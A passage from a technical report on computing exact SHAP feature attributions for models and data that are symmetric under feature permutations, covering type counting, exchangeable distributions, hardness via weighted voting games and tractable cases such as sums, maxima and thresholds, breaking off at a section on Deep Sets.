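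Features with different values can also be symmetric players when the difference never affects the output. Let f be the smaller of z1 and z2, with reference input (0, 0) and input (5, 1). Either feature on its own leaves the minimum at 0, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 0 and each feature receives 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi give SHAP values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same example, which result from taking the minimum over the known features only. Under their own definition of baseline SHAP, a missing feature has its reference value, which is 0 here.

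The lender's model is a similar case. Interventional SHAP gave the letter and the guarantor equal credit, even though the data violate the data condition because the letter always goes with the salary and the guarantor does not. Once either the letter or the guarantor is known to be present, the decision depends only on the salary.

Dependence in the data can also make players symmetric. Suppose feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, both have mean 1/2, and the model is f = z1. At the input (1, 1), either feature determines the output, so in conditional SHAP v({1}) = v({2}) = 1. Since v(∅) = 1/2, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/4. Interventional SHAP combines the known value of feature 2 with a random value of feature 1, so v({2}) = 1/2 and the SHAP values are 1/2 and 0. The two methods differ here because the proof for conditional SHAP applies the model condition only to inputs drawn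 from the data, and swapping a feature with its exact copy changes none of those inputs. Janzing and colleagues use this example to argue against conditional SHAP, since it credits a feature that the model does not use.

In an extreme case, conditional SHAP makes all features symmetric players for every model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider conditional SHAP computed directly from the training records, for an input that shares no feature value with any other record. Any single feature value then identifies the record, so every nonempty coalition has the value f(x), and each of the n features receives the same share, (f(x) − v(∅))/n. They trained a linear model that used only three of the ten features in a dataset of diabetes patients. According to their analysis, adding tiny noise to the data would give all ten features identical attributions. These SHAP values are trivial to compute, but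 they contain no information about which features the model uses.

Confirming that features i and j are symmetric players generally means comparing v(S ∪ {i}) with v(S ∪ {j}) for up to 2^(n−2) coalitions S. Some symmetric players don't meet the three conditions, but we can often verify the conditions from the structure of the model and the data without evaluating any coalitions.

### Which symmetries the game inherits

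The same reasoning that applies to exchanging two features works for any permutation π. Let πx be the input obtained from x by moving the value of each feature i to position π(i), and let πS be the set of positions π(i) for i in S. We write v_x for the game at the input x, since we now need to compare games at different inputs.

Suppose that f(πy) = f(y) for every input y, and that πZ has the same distribution as Z, or in baseline SHAP that πz = z. Then for every coalition S,

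v_πx(πS) = v_x(S).

This is another derivation from the definitions. For baseline SHAP, the value on the left is the model's output for an input that agrees with πx on πS and with z elsewhere. Since πz = z, we get the same input by first combining x on S with z elsewhere and then applying π. The model's output is the same before and after π, so the two sides are equal. For interventional SHAP, replace z with the random input πZ on the left and Z on the right. The same argument applies to each draw, and πZ and Z have the same distribution, so the averages agree. For conditional SHAP, replace Z with πZ in the definition:

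E[f(Z) | Z_πS = (πx)_πS] = E[f(πZ) | (πZ)_πS = (πx)_πS] = E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S].

The last step holds because f(πZ) = f(Z), and because πZ agrees with πx on πS exactly when Z agrees with x on S.

If πx = x, the identity becomes v_x(πS) = v_x(S), so π is a symmetry of the game. Otherwise, the identity relates the game at x to the game at πx and doesn't establish a symmetry within either one.

Even when the model and the data distribution are symmetric, a permutation π of the features is guaranteed to be a symmetry of the game only if it leaves x unchanged. For example, suppose the model adds up its inputs, and the features are independent and identically distributed with mean μ. Then v_x({i}) = v_x(∅) + x_i − μ for each feature i. If π changes x, then x_i ≠ x_π(i) for some i, so the coalitions {i} and {π(i)} have different values and π is not a symmetry of the game.

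Consider a fully symmetric model with six exchangeable features and the input (3, 7, 3, 7, 3, 7). All 720 permutations of the features leave the model and the data unchanged, but only 3! × 3! = 36 of them also leave the input unchanged, because they must rearrange the threes among themselves and the sevens among themselves. The features therefore form two types of three players each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 profiles instead of 64 coalitions.

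If the model is fully symmetric and the features are exchangeable, any two features with the same value are symmetric players, so when x has m distinct values, the game has at most m types. For 100 yes/no features, 63 yes and 37 no, there are at most 64 × 38 = 2,432 profiles, few enough for type counting to be fast. If all 100 values differ, swapping any two features changes x, so each feature may be its own type and the rule gives no reduction.

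The number of types can be smaller than m if some differences between values don't affect the model's output. For example, a model that counts how many inputs exceed a threshold has at most two types in interventional SHAP with exchangeable features, even when no two values are equal. All features above the threshold in x have the same effect when they join a coalition, and so do all those at or below it.

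Many models are symmetric only under some permutations. For instance, certain neural networks for heartbeat recordings give the same output when the signal shifts in time and wraps around at the end. Every shift leaves a completely flat recording unchanged, so if the data are also symmetric under shifts, the rule gives all time points equal SHAP values. But the time points, like the five people at the round table, need not be symmetric players, because a shift moves every time point at once.

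### Reusing explanations for reordered inputs

Permutations that change x don't reduce the number of types, but they can still save work when there are many predictions to explain. The games at x and πx are the same apart from the players' labels, and relabelling the players only relabels their Shapley values. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call this property anonymity and show that the symmetry axiom follows from it. Combined with the identity for v_πx, it gives

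φ_π(i)(πx) = φ_i(x),

where φ_i(x) is the SHAP value of feature i at the input x. In words, reordering the input reorders the SHAP values in the same way. Since (z1 + z2)³ gives 170 and 46 at (5, 1), it gives 46 and 170 at (1, 5).

One computation therefore covers every ordering of the same values. Ten features with five possible values each allow 5^10, or about 9.8 million, inputs. Only 1,001 of these are distinct up to reordering, so a table of SHAP values for those 1,001 would cover the rest. With 100 yes/no features, the number of yeses determines an input up to reordering, so 101 explanations cover all 2^100 inputs. Each explanation contains at most two different numbers, one for the yeses and one for the noes, so the whole table has only 200 entries.

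If we use a single reference input, the reordering must also leave it unchanged, or we must reorder it along with the input being explained. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reorders both inputs together.

This 2023 paper states that if the model treats two features alike, swapping them in both the input and the reference must swap their attributions. Attribution methods can meet this condition but not strong symmetry, and the paper constructs an example to show that more than one method meets it.

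Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) take the first route in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They prove the reordering property for methods that replace one feature at a time with its reference value, provided the model's symmetries leave the reference unchanged. In their experiments, methods that draw the reference at random often broke the property. Exact interventional SHAP with exchangeable features keeps the property because it averages over the whole distribution, but an estimate from a few random draws can break it.

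Reuse doesn't reduce the work of the first computation. If all the values in x differ, we still have to compute the SHAP values for one ordering of them from scratch, which is intractable for some symmetric models.

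## How are exact SHAP values computed when features take only a few values?

When the model is fully symmetric and the features are exchangeable, features that can take only a few values, such as yes/no answers or ratings from 1 to 5, fall into few types, so there are few coalition values to compute. Each coalition value is an average over all possible settings of the unknown features, which can be slow to compute directly because 50 unknown yes/no features have 2^50 settings. The same symmetry makes these averages fast to compute too, so computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time for any fixed number k of possible values per feature.

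The derivation combines type counting with published results on exchangeable distributions. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) settled the complexity of conditional SHAP for many other combinations of model and data, and listed "tractable symmetric probability spaces" among the cases for future work.

### The algorithm

The output of a fully symmetric model depends only on the counts c = (c_1, …, c_k), where c_a is the number of features with the value a. Write g(c) for that output. The algorithm has four steps:

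1. Group the features by their value in x. Each group is a type, and n_a is the number of features with the value a.
2. Run the model once for each possible list of counts and store the outputs g(c).
3. For each profile s, average the stored outputs over the possible counts u of the unknown features: v(s) = Σ_u P(u | s) × g(s + u).
4. Put these values into the type-counting formula, once per type.

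In conditional SHAP, P(u | s) is the probability that the unknown features have the counts u, given the known values. In interventional SHAP, it is the probability that the unknown features have the counts u, without conditioning on the known values. In baseline SHAP with the same reference value for every feature, only one u is possible, so v(s) is a single stored output.

With binary features, there are at most (n/2 + 1)^2 profiles, and each average has at most n + 1 terms, so the total is O(n³). With k values, there are O(n^k) profiles and each average has O(n^(k−1)) terms, so the total is O(n^(2k−1)). This is polynomial for every fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

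Conditional SHAP has a faster route. Suppose the known features have the counts s, and we learn the value of one more. The average output before we learn it equals the average of what we would expect afterwards:

v(s) = Σ_a P(next value is a | s) × v(s + e_a),

where s + e_a stands for s with one more feature of value a. Starting from the stored outputs, where every feature is known, we can work backwards to v(∅) and fill in a table with one entry for every list of known counts. Some of these entries are not profiles of x, because they contain more features of some value than x does, but the calculation needs them along the way. The table takes O(n^k) steps, or O(n²) for binary features.

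### Why exchangeability makes the averages easy

If the features are exchangeable, every arrangement of the same values has the same probability. Let p(c) be the probability of any one arrangement with counts c. If r features are unknown, they can have the counts u in M(u) = r!/(u_1! × … × u_k!) arrangements, so in conditional SHAP

P(u | s) = M(u) p(s + u) / Σ_u′ M(u′) p(s + u′).

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible value counts among the r unknown features. For binary features it has r + 1 terms, whereas a sum over individual settings would have 2^r.

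Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, prove a general version of this. They consider distributions in which the probability of an input depends only on some summary of it, such as the number of ones. The probability of a partial observation is then a sum with one term for each value of the summary. Each term is the probability of a single input with that value, multiplied by the number of inputs that have that value and agree with the observation. If each term can be computed efficiently, the total time is polynomial in the number of values the summary can take, which is n + 1 for the number of ones among n bits.

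The features can be strongly dependent. In one of Niepert and Van den Broeck's examples, the probability that a particular set of c people in a group are the smokers is proportional to e^(1.5c²). A given person smokes with probability 82 percent if nobody else does, and 99 percent if one other person does. No two people's habits are independent, even when we know everyone else's, so methods that exploit independence don't help. We can still compute any of these probabilities by counting smokers.

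*Exchangeable Variable Models* (Niepert and Domingos, 2014) gives another way to picture an exchangeable distribution. Three exchangeable bits behave like draws from one of four urns, each holding three balls, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 black balls respectively and the rest white. You pick an urn at random, with fixed probabilities, then draw its balls one at a time without replacement, recording 1 for black and 0 for white. The four urn probabilities describe the distribution completely. If they are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, the bits are independent fair coin flips. If the two urns with both colors have probability 1/2 each, the bits can never all agree, so they are negatively correlated.

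For n bits there are n + 1 urn probabilities, one for each possible number of ones. Niepert and Domingos show that the maximum-likelihood estimate of each is the fraction of records with that number of ones. In effect, the estimate replaces each record with all its reorderings, equally weighted.

Replacing the raw records with a histogram of counts makes conditional SHAP much easier to compute. Raw records are rarely exchangeable, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional SHAP with them as the distribution is #P-hard in general, even for models that return one of the features. Interventional SHAP can be much easier on the same data. For decision trees and linear regression, Marzouk and colleagues list it as computable in polynomial time and the conditional version as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. SHAP values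 computed from the histogram describe the smoothed distribution, so they are a fair substitute only if the order of the features doesn't matter in the population.

Conditional SHAP can be NP-hard even when conditional probabilities are quick to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for a naive Bayes distribution, where one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent of each other, and a model that returns the influential feature. The other features can each depend on it to a different degree, so two coalitions of the same size can have different values, and there may be exponentially many different values to add up. Exchangeability makes each value easy to compute and leaves few different values to add up.

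### Majority of three

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three binary features are 1, and 0 otherwise, and the input is (1, 1, 0). There are two types, the two ones and the single zero. A profile is a pair (number of known ones, number of known zeros), so there are 3 × 2 = 6 profiles.

Suppose first that the features are independent fair coin flips. If we know only one of the ones, the output is 1 unless both unknown features are 0, so v(1, 0) = 3/4. If we know only the zero, the output is 1 only when both unknown features are 1, so v(0, 1) = 1/4. The first column of values in the table gives all six.

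The other two columns are for dependent bits from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one black and one white ball. After each draw, we put the ball back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again. Three black balls in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two black balls and a white one have probability 1/12 in each of the three possible orders, for a total of 1/4. The bits are therefore exchangeable, and the number of ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

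| Profile | Fair independent bits | Pólya urn, conditional | Pólya urn, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 3/4 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP values** | 1/3, 1/3, −1/6 | 13/36, 13/36, −2/9 | 11/36, 11/36, −1/9 |

For the conditional value v(1, 0), we know that one feature is 1. The other two can contain no ones (weight 1 × 1/12), one 1 in either position (weight 2 × 1/12), or two ones (weight 1 × 1/4). These weights add up to 1/2, and the last two cases give a majority, so v(1, 0) = (1/6 + 1/4)/(1/2) = 5/6.

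To get the share of feature 1, we go through what the other two features could have contributed before it joins. With fair independent bits, it adds 1/4 to the empty coalition, 1/4 to the other one, 1/4 to the zero, and 1/2 to both together. The weights of these coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the share is

1/12 + 1/24 + 1/24 + 1/6 = 1/3.

Feature 2 has the same share, so by efficiency feature 3 gets 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. For the Pólya urn in conditional SHAP, the four marginal contributions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the share is their weighted sum, 1/9 + 1/36 + 1/18 + 1/6 = 13/36.

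Dependence between the bits gives the known bit more credit in conditional SHAP and less in interventional SHAP. In conditional SHAP, a known 1 makes further ones more likely, so it is stronger evidence for a majority of ones than it would be if the bits were independent. Interventional SHAP leaves out that evidence but keeps the dependence between the two unknown bits, which agree two times in three instead of half the time. When they agree, they determine the majority, so the known bit affects the result less often.

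### From three features to a hundred

With three features there are only eight coalitions, so grouping them into six profiles saves almost nothing. With 100 binary features, 60 of them ones, 61 × 41 = 2,501 profiles replace 2^100 coalitions. The model needs to run only 101 times, once for each possible number of ones. Summing over the unknown counts separately for each profile takes 127,551 terms, while working backwards one feature at a time in conditional SHAP takes about 10,000. All of this is quick on a laptop.

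The calculation takes much longer when features have more possible values. The table is for 100 features divided as evenly as possible among k values in x, the split that gives the most profiles. As before, one run of the model takes a millisecond.

| Possible values (k) | Profiles | Runs of the model | Time for the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,601 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 40,460 | 5,151 | 5 seconds |
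| 5 | 4.1 million | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 26 billion | 4.3 trillion | 135 years |

So yes/no features and short rating scales are feasible at this size, but a ten-point scale is not, even though the running time is polynomial in both cases.

The number of runs depends on the values the features could take, while the number of profiles depends only on the values in x. If all 100 features are rated 7 on a ten-point scale, the game has a single type and 101 profiles. Every feature receives (f(x) − v(∅))/100. But v(∅) is still an average over all 4.3 trillion lists of counts, unless the model has further structure that simplifies the average.

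### Several blocks of interchangeable features

Few models treat all their features alike, but a model might treat the features within each block alike. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 yes/no questions about symptoms, 20 about past illnesses and 20 about family history, and the model uses only the number of yeses in each block. Suppose also that swapping any two questions in the same block leaves the data distribution unchanged. Then two features are symmetric players if they are in the same block and have the same value in the input x.

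If half the answers in each block are yes, there are six types of ten features each, which gives 11^6 = 1,771,561 profiles. Full enumeration would require going through 2^60 coalitions, or about 10^18. The model has 21^3 = 9,261 distinct inputs, so computing all its outputs takes about nine seconds at a millisecond per run.

Computing the 1.8 million averages takes more computation than running the model. The number of yeses among the unknown features in a block can take between 1 and 21 values, 11 on average, so a profile has an average of 11^3 = 1,331 terms, and all the profiles together have 11^9, or about 2.4 billion. If the blocks are independent, we can average over one block at a time and reuse the intermediate results, which reduces the total to about 23 million.

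Niepert and Domingos build classifiers on this pattern. For each class, they divide binary features into blocks that are independent of each other, with the features inside each block exchangeable. The blocks can range from single features, which gives naive Bayes, to one block containing all the features. Every such model has kn + k − 1 free parameters for k classes and n features, so allowing dependence within blocks adds no parameters to naive Bayes. The classifiers beat standard ones, including support vector machines, on many datasets with large numbers of mostly zero features.

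These classifiers satisfy both the model condition and the data condition by construction, because the predicted probability of a class and the probability of the input both depend only on the number of ones in each block. The blocks can differ between classes, and then two features are guaranteed to be interchangeable only if they share a block in every class. For example, if one class has the blocks {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and the other has {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the blocks to use for SHAP are {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}.

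### Groups that trade places as a whole

Features can also be interchangeable only in groups. Suppose a model predicts the total medical costs of 20 people from two yes/no features per person, whether they smoke and whether they have cancer. The order of the people shouldn't matter. But swapping two people's smoking habits while leaving their cancer diagnoses in place can change both the prediction and the probability of the data. Two people's smoking features are therefore not symmetric players in general, even if their values are the same.

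Niepert and Van den Broeck use these two features as an example of what they call an exchangeable decomposition. They prove that probabilities remain easy to compute if each group has a bounded number of features, because it is enough to count the people with each combination of values. For the 20 people, there are 1,771 possible lists of counts.

We can group the coalitions in a similar way. There are four kinds of people in x, and for each person a coalition can include neither feature, only smoking, only cancer, or both. Two coalitions have equal values if, within each kind, each of these four patterns occurs for the same number of people. This is because we can then turn one coalition into the other by swapping people of the same kind, who have identical feature values. With five people of each kind, there are 56 possible sets of pattern counts per kind, which gives 56^4 ≈ 9.8 million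 cases, compared with 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion coalitions.

Reordering whole groups of features can therefore also give an exponential saving, if there are enough possible reorderings. Twenty people at a round table can be rotated in only 20 ways, but they can trade places in 20! ways. The exponents are larger than for interchangeable individual features. With two yes/no features per person, the number of cases can grow like the 12th power of the number of people, and with three, like the 56th.

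### One attribution per type

The method seems to need the least computation when the explanation is least detailed. Symmetric players receive equal shares, so a game with m types of player has at most m distinct SHAP values. For a fully symmetric model with 100 exchangeable yes/no features, each input has at most two, one for each feature value.

If 60 features are ones with SHAP value a and 40 are zeros with SHAP value b, efficiency requires 60a + 40b = f(x) − v(∅), so a and b are not independent. Someone who knows the prediction and the average output therefore learns only one new number from the explanation. With m types, they learn at most m − 1. A larger m allows a more informative explanation but also increases the number of profiles.

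The remaining number does carry some information. In the majority example, each 1 receives 12/36, 13/36 or 11/36 depending on the data and the version of SHAP, even though the prediction exceeds the average by 1/2 in all three columns. But SHAP isn't needed to see that the ones favoured a majority and the zero opposed it. For a model known to be fully symmetric, a plot of its output against the number of ones would usually be more useful.

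The objection is weaker when there are several blocks. Suppose a lender approves an application if it has both of two required documents and at least one of two possible guarantors, and each of the four is present in half of all applications, independently of the others. An applicant has both documents and one guarantor. The average output is 3/16, and the four SHAP values must add up to 13/16:

| Feature | SHAP value |
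|---|---|
| Each document | 61/192 ≈ 0.318 |
| Guarantor who is present | 45/192 ≈ 0.234 |
| Guarantor who is absent | −11/192 ≈ −0.057 |

A document counts for more than the guarantor, and the missing guarantor counts only slightly against the applicant. People want this kind of comparison between blocks from SHAP, and the equal values within a block are correct because the model treats the documents interchangeably. The questionnaire with three blocks would give up to six different values, five of them new. An explanation with one line per type would also be easier to read than one with 60 separate bars.

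Exact values are also useful for testing approximate methods, even when the explanations are uninteresting. Researchers usually have exact values only for small problems. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of sampling methods, compares estimates with exact values in an example with ten features, and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes exact values only for datasets with few features. With symmetric models, researchers can compute exact values for a hundred features or more, and an estimator that treats the model as a black box can't use the symmetry.

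A test model can be too simple to reveal an estimator's error. *Shapley Values* examines an estimator that adds the features in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages each feature's two marginal contributions. If the value function has no interactions among more than two features, a single order and its reverse give the exact answer. Majority-of-three is a harder test: with fair independent bits and the order 1, 2, 3, the estimator gives 3/8, 1/4 and −1/8, while the exact values are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6.

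Features 1 and 2 are symmetric players and should have received equal estimates, so the error would be visible here even without the exact values. But equal estimates can also be wrong, and good results on symmetric models may not carry over to other models. In a symmetric game, coalitions of the same size have few distinct values, which favours estimators that sample each size separately.

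## Can SHAP be intractable even when the model treats all features alike?

Yes. A model that outputs 1 if its inputs add up to at least q, and 0 otherwise, treats all features alike and takes almost no time to run, but its exact SHAP values are #P-hard to compute when the features can take large, distinct values. Swapping any two of these values changes the input x, so the model's symmetry doesn't guarantee even one pair of symmetric players.

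### A voting game inside a symmetric model

Suppose the input x = (a_1, …, a_n) has positive whole-number entries and the reference input is all zeros. In baseline SHAP, an unknown feature then adds nothing to the sum, so v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S add up to at least q, and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted voting game in which feature i is a voter with a_i votes. As on the Security Council, feature i's SHAP value is the probability that it completes a winning coalition.

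For x = (4, 3, 2, 1) and q = 6, the coalitions that each feature turns into winning ones are:

| Feature value | Coalitions it completes | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | {3}, {2}, {3, 2}, {3, 1}, {2, 1} | 5/12 |
| 3 | {4}, {4, 1}, {2, 1} | 3/12 |
| 2 | {4}, {4, 1}, {3, 1} | 3/12 |
| 1 | {3, 2} | 1/12 |

All these coalitions have one or two members, and in a game with four players both sizes have weight 1/12.

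The features with values 3 and 2 are symmetric players even though their values differ. Adding either one to a coalition that contains neither brings the total to at least 6 if the coalition includes the 4, and leaves it below 6 otherwise. The game therefore has three types and 12 profiles instead of 16 coalitions. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) gives a more extreme case, with votes of 8, 7 and 2 and a threshold of 9. Any two voters reach the threshold together and none reaches it alone, so all three are symmetric.

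We can't rely on such coincidences. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the Shapley value of a weighted voting game is #P-hard. The proof, as Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra describe it, starts from the subset-sum problem of counting how many subsets of the whole numbers s_1, …, s_m add up to a target t. This is #P-hard even if we know in advance that all such subsets have the same size k.

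Now set up a voting game with m + 1 voters, who have 1, s_1, …, s_m votes, and a threshold of t + 1. The voter with a single vote makes the difference only if the voters ahead of it have exactly t votes between them. Each set of k predecessors has the weight k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!, so the single-vote voter's share is

φ = (number of subsets that add up to t) × k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!.

Dividing the share by the known factor gives the count. In the last row of the table, for example, the numbers are 4, 3 and 2 and the target is 5. Only one subset, {3, 2}, adds up to 5, so the share is 1 × 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12. A polynomial-time method for computing the SHAP values of this symmetric model would therefore solve a #P-hard counting problem in polynomial time.

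The same game shows that even identifying the types can be hard, by an argument made in this report. If we add a feature with the value 0, it is a null player. The feature with the value 1 has the same type as this null player exactly when no subset of the s_j adds up to t. A polynomial-time algorithm that always identified the types would therefore also solve the subset-sum decision problem, which is NP-complete.

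Marzouk and colleagues also used weighted voting games to prove that baseline SHAP is intractable for neural networks. In their construction, the votes are weights inside the network, the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros. The network is not symmetric because it weights its features differently, so their proof leaves open whether symmetry would help. Moving the votes from the model into the input makes the model symmetric without changing the game.

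Repeated values make the problem easier again. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings derive polynomial-time formulas for voters with at most three different numbers of votes among them in *A Randomized Method for the Shapley Value for the Voting Game*. Suppose one feature has the value 10, forty others have the value 1, and the threshold is 25. The large feature brings the total to the threshold if between 15 and 24 of the small ones come before it. These are 10 of its 41 equally likely positions, so its SHAP value is 10/41.

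### Independent, identically distributed features

Exchangeable data makes the averages in v(S) easy to compute when features have only a few possible values. When they have many, SHAP can remain #P-hard even if the features are independent and identically distributed. This hardness result is another of this report's own derivations, and it follows from Deng and Papadimitriou's theorem.

The result for interventional SHAP follows almost immediately from the one for baseline SHAP. Features that always equal 0 are independent and identically distributed, and with that background interventional SHAP equals baseline SHAP with reference 0. But the input x then has probability zero, so conditional SHAP is undefined. The conditional version can be included by making each feature independently 0 with probability 1 − ε and each of the values a_1, …, a_n with probability ε/n. Then x can occur, and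 conditional and interventional SHAP agree because the features are independent.

Write v_ε for the new game and v for the voting game.

1. At most n features are unknown, and each is nonzero with probability ε. All of them are therefore 0 with probability at least 1 − nε, and then the model outputs v(S). Otherwise its output differs from v(S) by at most 1. So v_ε(S) is within nε of v(S).
2. Each marginal contribution therefore moves by at most 2nε, and so does their weighted average, the SHAP value.
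3. In the voting game every marginal contribution is 0 or 1, and every weight is a whole number divided by n!. The exact SHAP values are therefore multiples of 1/n!. If 2nε is less than half of 1/n!, rounding the new SHAP value to the nearest multiple of 1/n! recovers the old one.

Any ε below 1/(4n × n!) is small enough. Writing down such an ε takes at most about n log n digits, because n! is at most n^n. For 100 features, ε = 10^−161 works and takes 161 decimal places. The description of the distribution therefore has polynomial length, so a polynomial-time method for SHAP on this distribution would compute the voting game's Shapley values in polynomial time.

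The distribution is artificial, since almost every record it produces is all zeros. The result rules out a polynomial-time method that works for all independent, identically distributed features, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. It doesn't show that any particular realistic distribution is hard.

### Sums, averages and maxima

Other symmetric models have SHAP values that are easy to compute even if no two features are equal. Few or none of the players in these games need to be symmetric, so type counting doesn't help. Averaging by coalition size or splitting the game into simpler ones reduces the computation instead.

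The simplest case is a model that outputs the sum of its inputs. Each feature's SHAP value is then x_i − z_i in baseline SHAP, and x_i minus the feature's average value in interventional SHAP. If the model outputs the mean of its n inputs, we divide these values by n.

The mean is less simple if missing elements drop out altogether instead of taking a reference value. Khani and Assent (2026), in *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates*, study this version, where v(S) is the mean of the values in S alone and the empty coalition is worth 0. With H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and T the total of all n values, the share of element i is

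φ_i = (1/n) × [x_i + (H_n − 1)/(n − 1) × (n x_i − T)].

For the values 2, 4 and 10, this gives −13/18, 14/18 and 95/18, while baseline SHAP with reference 0 gives 2/3, 4/3 and 10/3. Both sets of shares are easy to compute and add up to the mean, 16/3. In the first set, the 2 has a negative share because adding it usually lowers the average of the elements already present.

For the maximum, we only need to sort the values. Take x = (1, 3, 6) with reference 0, so that v(S) is the largest value in S. We can build the maximum up in layers:

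- The first unit, from 0 to 1, is present if the coalition contains any of the three features. They split it equally, 1/3 each.
- The next two units, from 1 to 3, are present if it contains the 3 or the 6. These two features receive 1 each.
- The last three units, from 3 to 6, require the 6, which receives all 3.

The SHAP values are 1/3, 4/3 and 13/3, which add up to 6. No two features are symmetric players in the whole game, but within each layer every feature is either a null player or symmetric to all the other non-null players. By linearity, we can add each feature's values across the layers to get its SHAP value.

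Economists know this as the airport game, in which the planes that need a given stretch of runway split its cost equally. Muns (2011), in *A Note on the Shapley Value for Characteristic Functions on Bipartitions*, credits Littlechild and Owen with showing in 1973 that the number of steps in the computation is proportional to the number of players.

We can check from the definitions that the layers also work for the median and any other rank. The median of three values reaches a level when at least two of the values do, so a layer now counts only when at least two features reach it, instead of one. For x = (1, 3, 6), the first layer still gives 1/3 to each feature, and the second still gives 1 each to the 3 and the 6. Only one feature reaches the third layer, so that layer never counts. The SHAP values are 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3, which add up to the median, 3.

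Khani and Assent prove that no formula based on a fixed number of power sums (the sum of the values, the sum of their squares, and so on) can give the Shapley values for the maximum or the median. For example, the sets {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} have the same size, sum and sum of squares, but their maxima are 6 and 7. The proof rules out one kind of formula but does not show that the Shapley values are hard to compute, since sorting avoids the problem.

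The maximum stays tractable if the reference is random and the features are independent and identically distributed. The value of a coalition then depends only on its size and its largest known value. For 100 features, there are 5,051 combinations of size and largest known value, including the empty coalition, and binomial coefficients give the number of coalitions in each.

### Polynomials of low degree

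Suppose the model is a polynomial that treats all its variables alike, such as (z_1 + … + z_n)³, and the reference is 0. If we multiply it out, each term is 0 unless all of its variables are known, so those variables share its value equally, as in the simple games u_T. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has at most (n + 1)^d terms, so computing the SHAP values this way takes polynomial time for any fixed d.

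We rarely have to go through the terms one by one. Let P_1 be the sum of the values in x and P_2 the sum of their squares. For the cube of the sum, collecting the terms gives

φ_i = x_i P_1² + x_i (P_2 − x_i P_1)/2.

At x = (5, 1), P_1 = 6 and P_2 = 26, so the formula gives 180 − 10 = 170 and 36 + 10 = 46, the values Sundararajan and Najmi found. With a thousand features, the calculation would take two passes through the data.

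Khani and Assent prove more generally that if v(S) is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of power sums of the values in S, then each player's Shapley value is a polynomial in that player's own value, and its coefficients depend only on n and the power sums of the whole input. The coefficients in v(S) may depend on the size of S, so the theorem covers a random reference with independent, identically distributed features, where averaging over the unknown features produces this dependence.

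This method cannot handle the threshold model. A polynomial in the total that is 0 at every total from 0 to q − 1 and 1 at q must have degree at least q, so the degree grows with the threshold.

### Small whole numbers

For thresholds, we can use the fact that many coalitions have the same sum. Let c(k, s) be the number of coalitions of size k whose values add up to s. We start with only the empty coalition and bring in the features one at a time. When a feature with value a comes in, each existing coalition can either stay as it is or gain the new feature, so

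new c(k, s) = old c(k, s) + old c(k − 1, s − a).

To find the share of feature i, we build this table from the other features. For the threshold model, only sums from q − a_i to q − 1 count, because adding a_i raises them to at least q. For the 4 in x = (4, 3, 2, 1), the other features give sums of 1, 2 and 3 at size 1 and sums of 3, 4 and 5 at size 2. With q = 6, sums from 2 to 5 count, which covers two coalitions of size 1 and three of size 2. Each has weight 1/12, so the share is again 5/12.

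In *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value*, Illés (2022) credits Mann and Shapley with the first algorithm of this kind for voting games. Illés extends the idea to every game in which v(S) is a function g of the sum of the members' weights a_i. The function can be arbitrarily irregular, because the algorithm only looks up g(s + a_i) − g(s) for each sum s.

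Type counting was infeasible for 100 features on a ten-point scale. But if the model depends only on the total of the ratings, that total is at most 1,000, so with 100 features the table has about 100,000 entries. Filling it in takes about 10 million additions. To leave out one feature, we can reverse that feature's update in another 100,000 steps instead of rebuilding the table.

The method also handles random references if the features are independent and identically distributed. The total of any r unknown features then has the same distribution, so the average v(S) depends only on the size and sum of S. We compute v(S) once for each entry in the table and then proceed as before.

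These algorithms are pseudo-polynomial, meaning that their running time grows with the size of the numbers rather than the number of digits needed to write them. Adding a digit to every value makes the table ten times as large. With 100 incomes of up to a million dollars, recorded to the cent, the table would have about 10^12 entries. The hard examples in Deng and Papadimitriou's proof need numbers whose digit count grows with the number of features, so their theorem is consistent with these algorithms. Rounding values to a coarser scale shrinks the table but introduces error into the answer.

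If the values are too long for a table, we can still save work because only the total matters. We can split 50 features into two halves of 25, list the 33.5 million subtotals in each half, sort them by subset size and sum, and count the pairs that fall in the required range. This standard technique takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n, which is still exponential but about doubles the number of features we can handle.

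### What this means for Deep Sets

A Deep Sets model is a neural network for inputs whose order doesn't matter, such as the points in a 3D scan. It has the form

f(z) = ρ(ψ(z_1) + … + ψ(z_n)),

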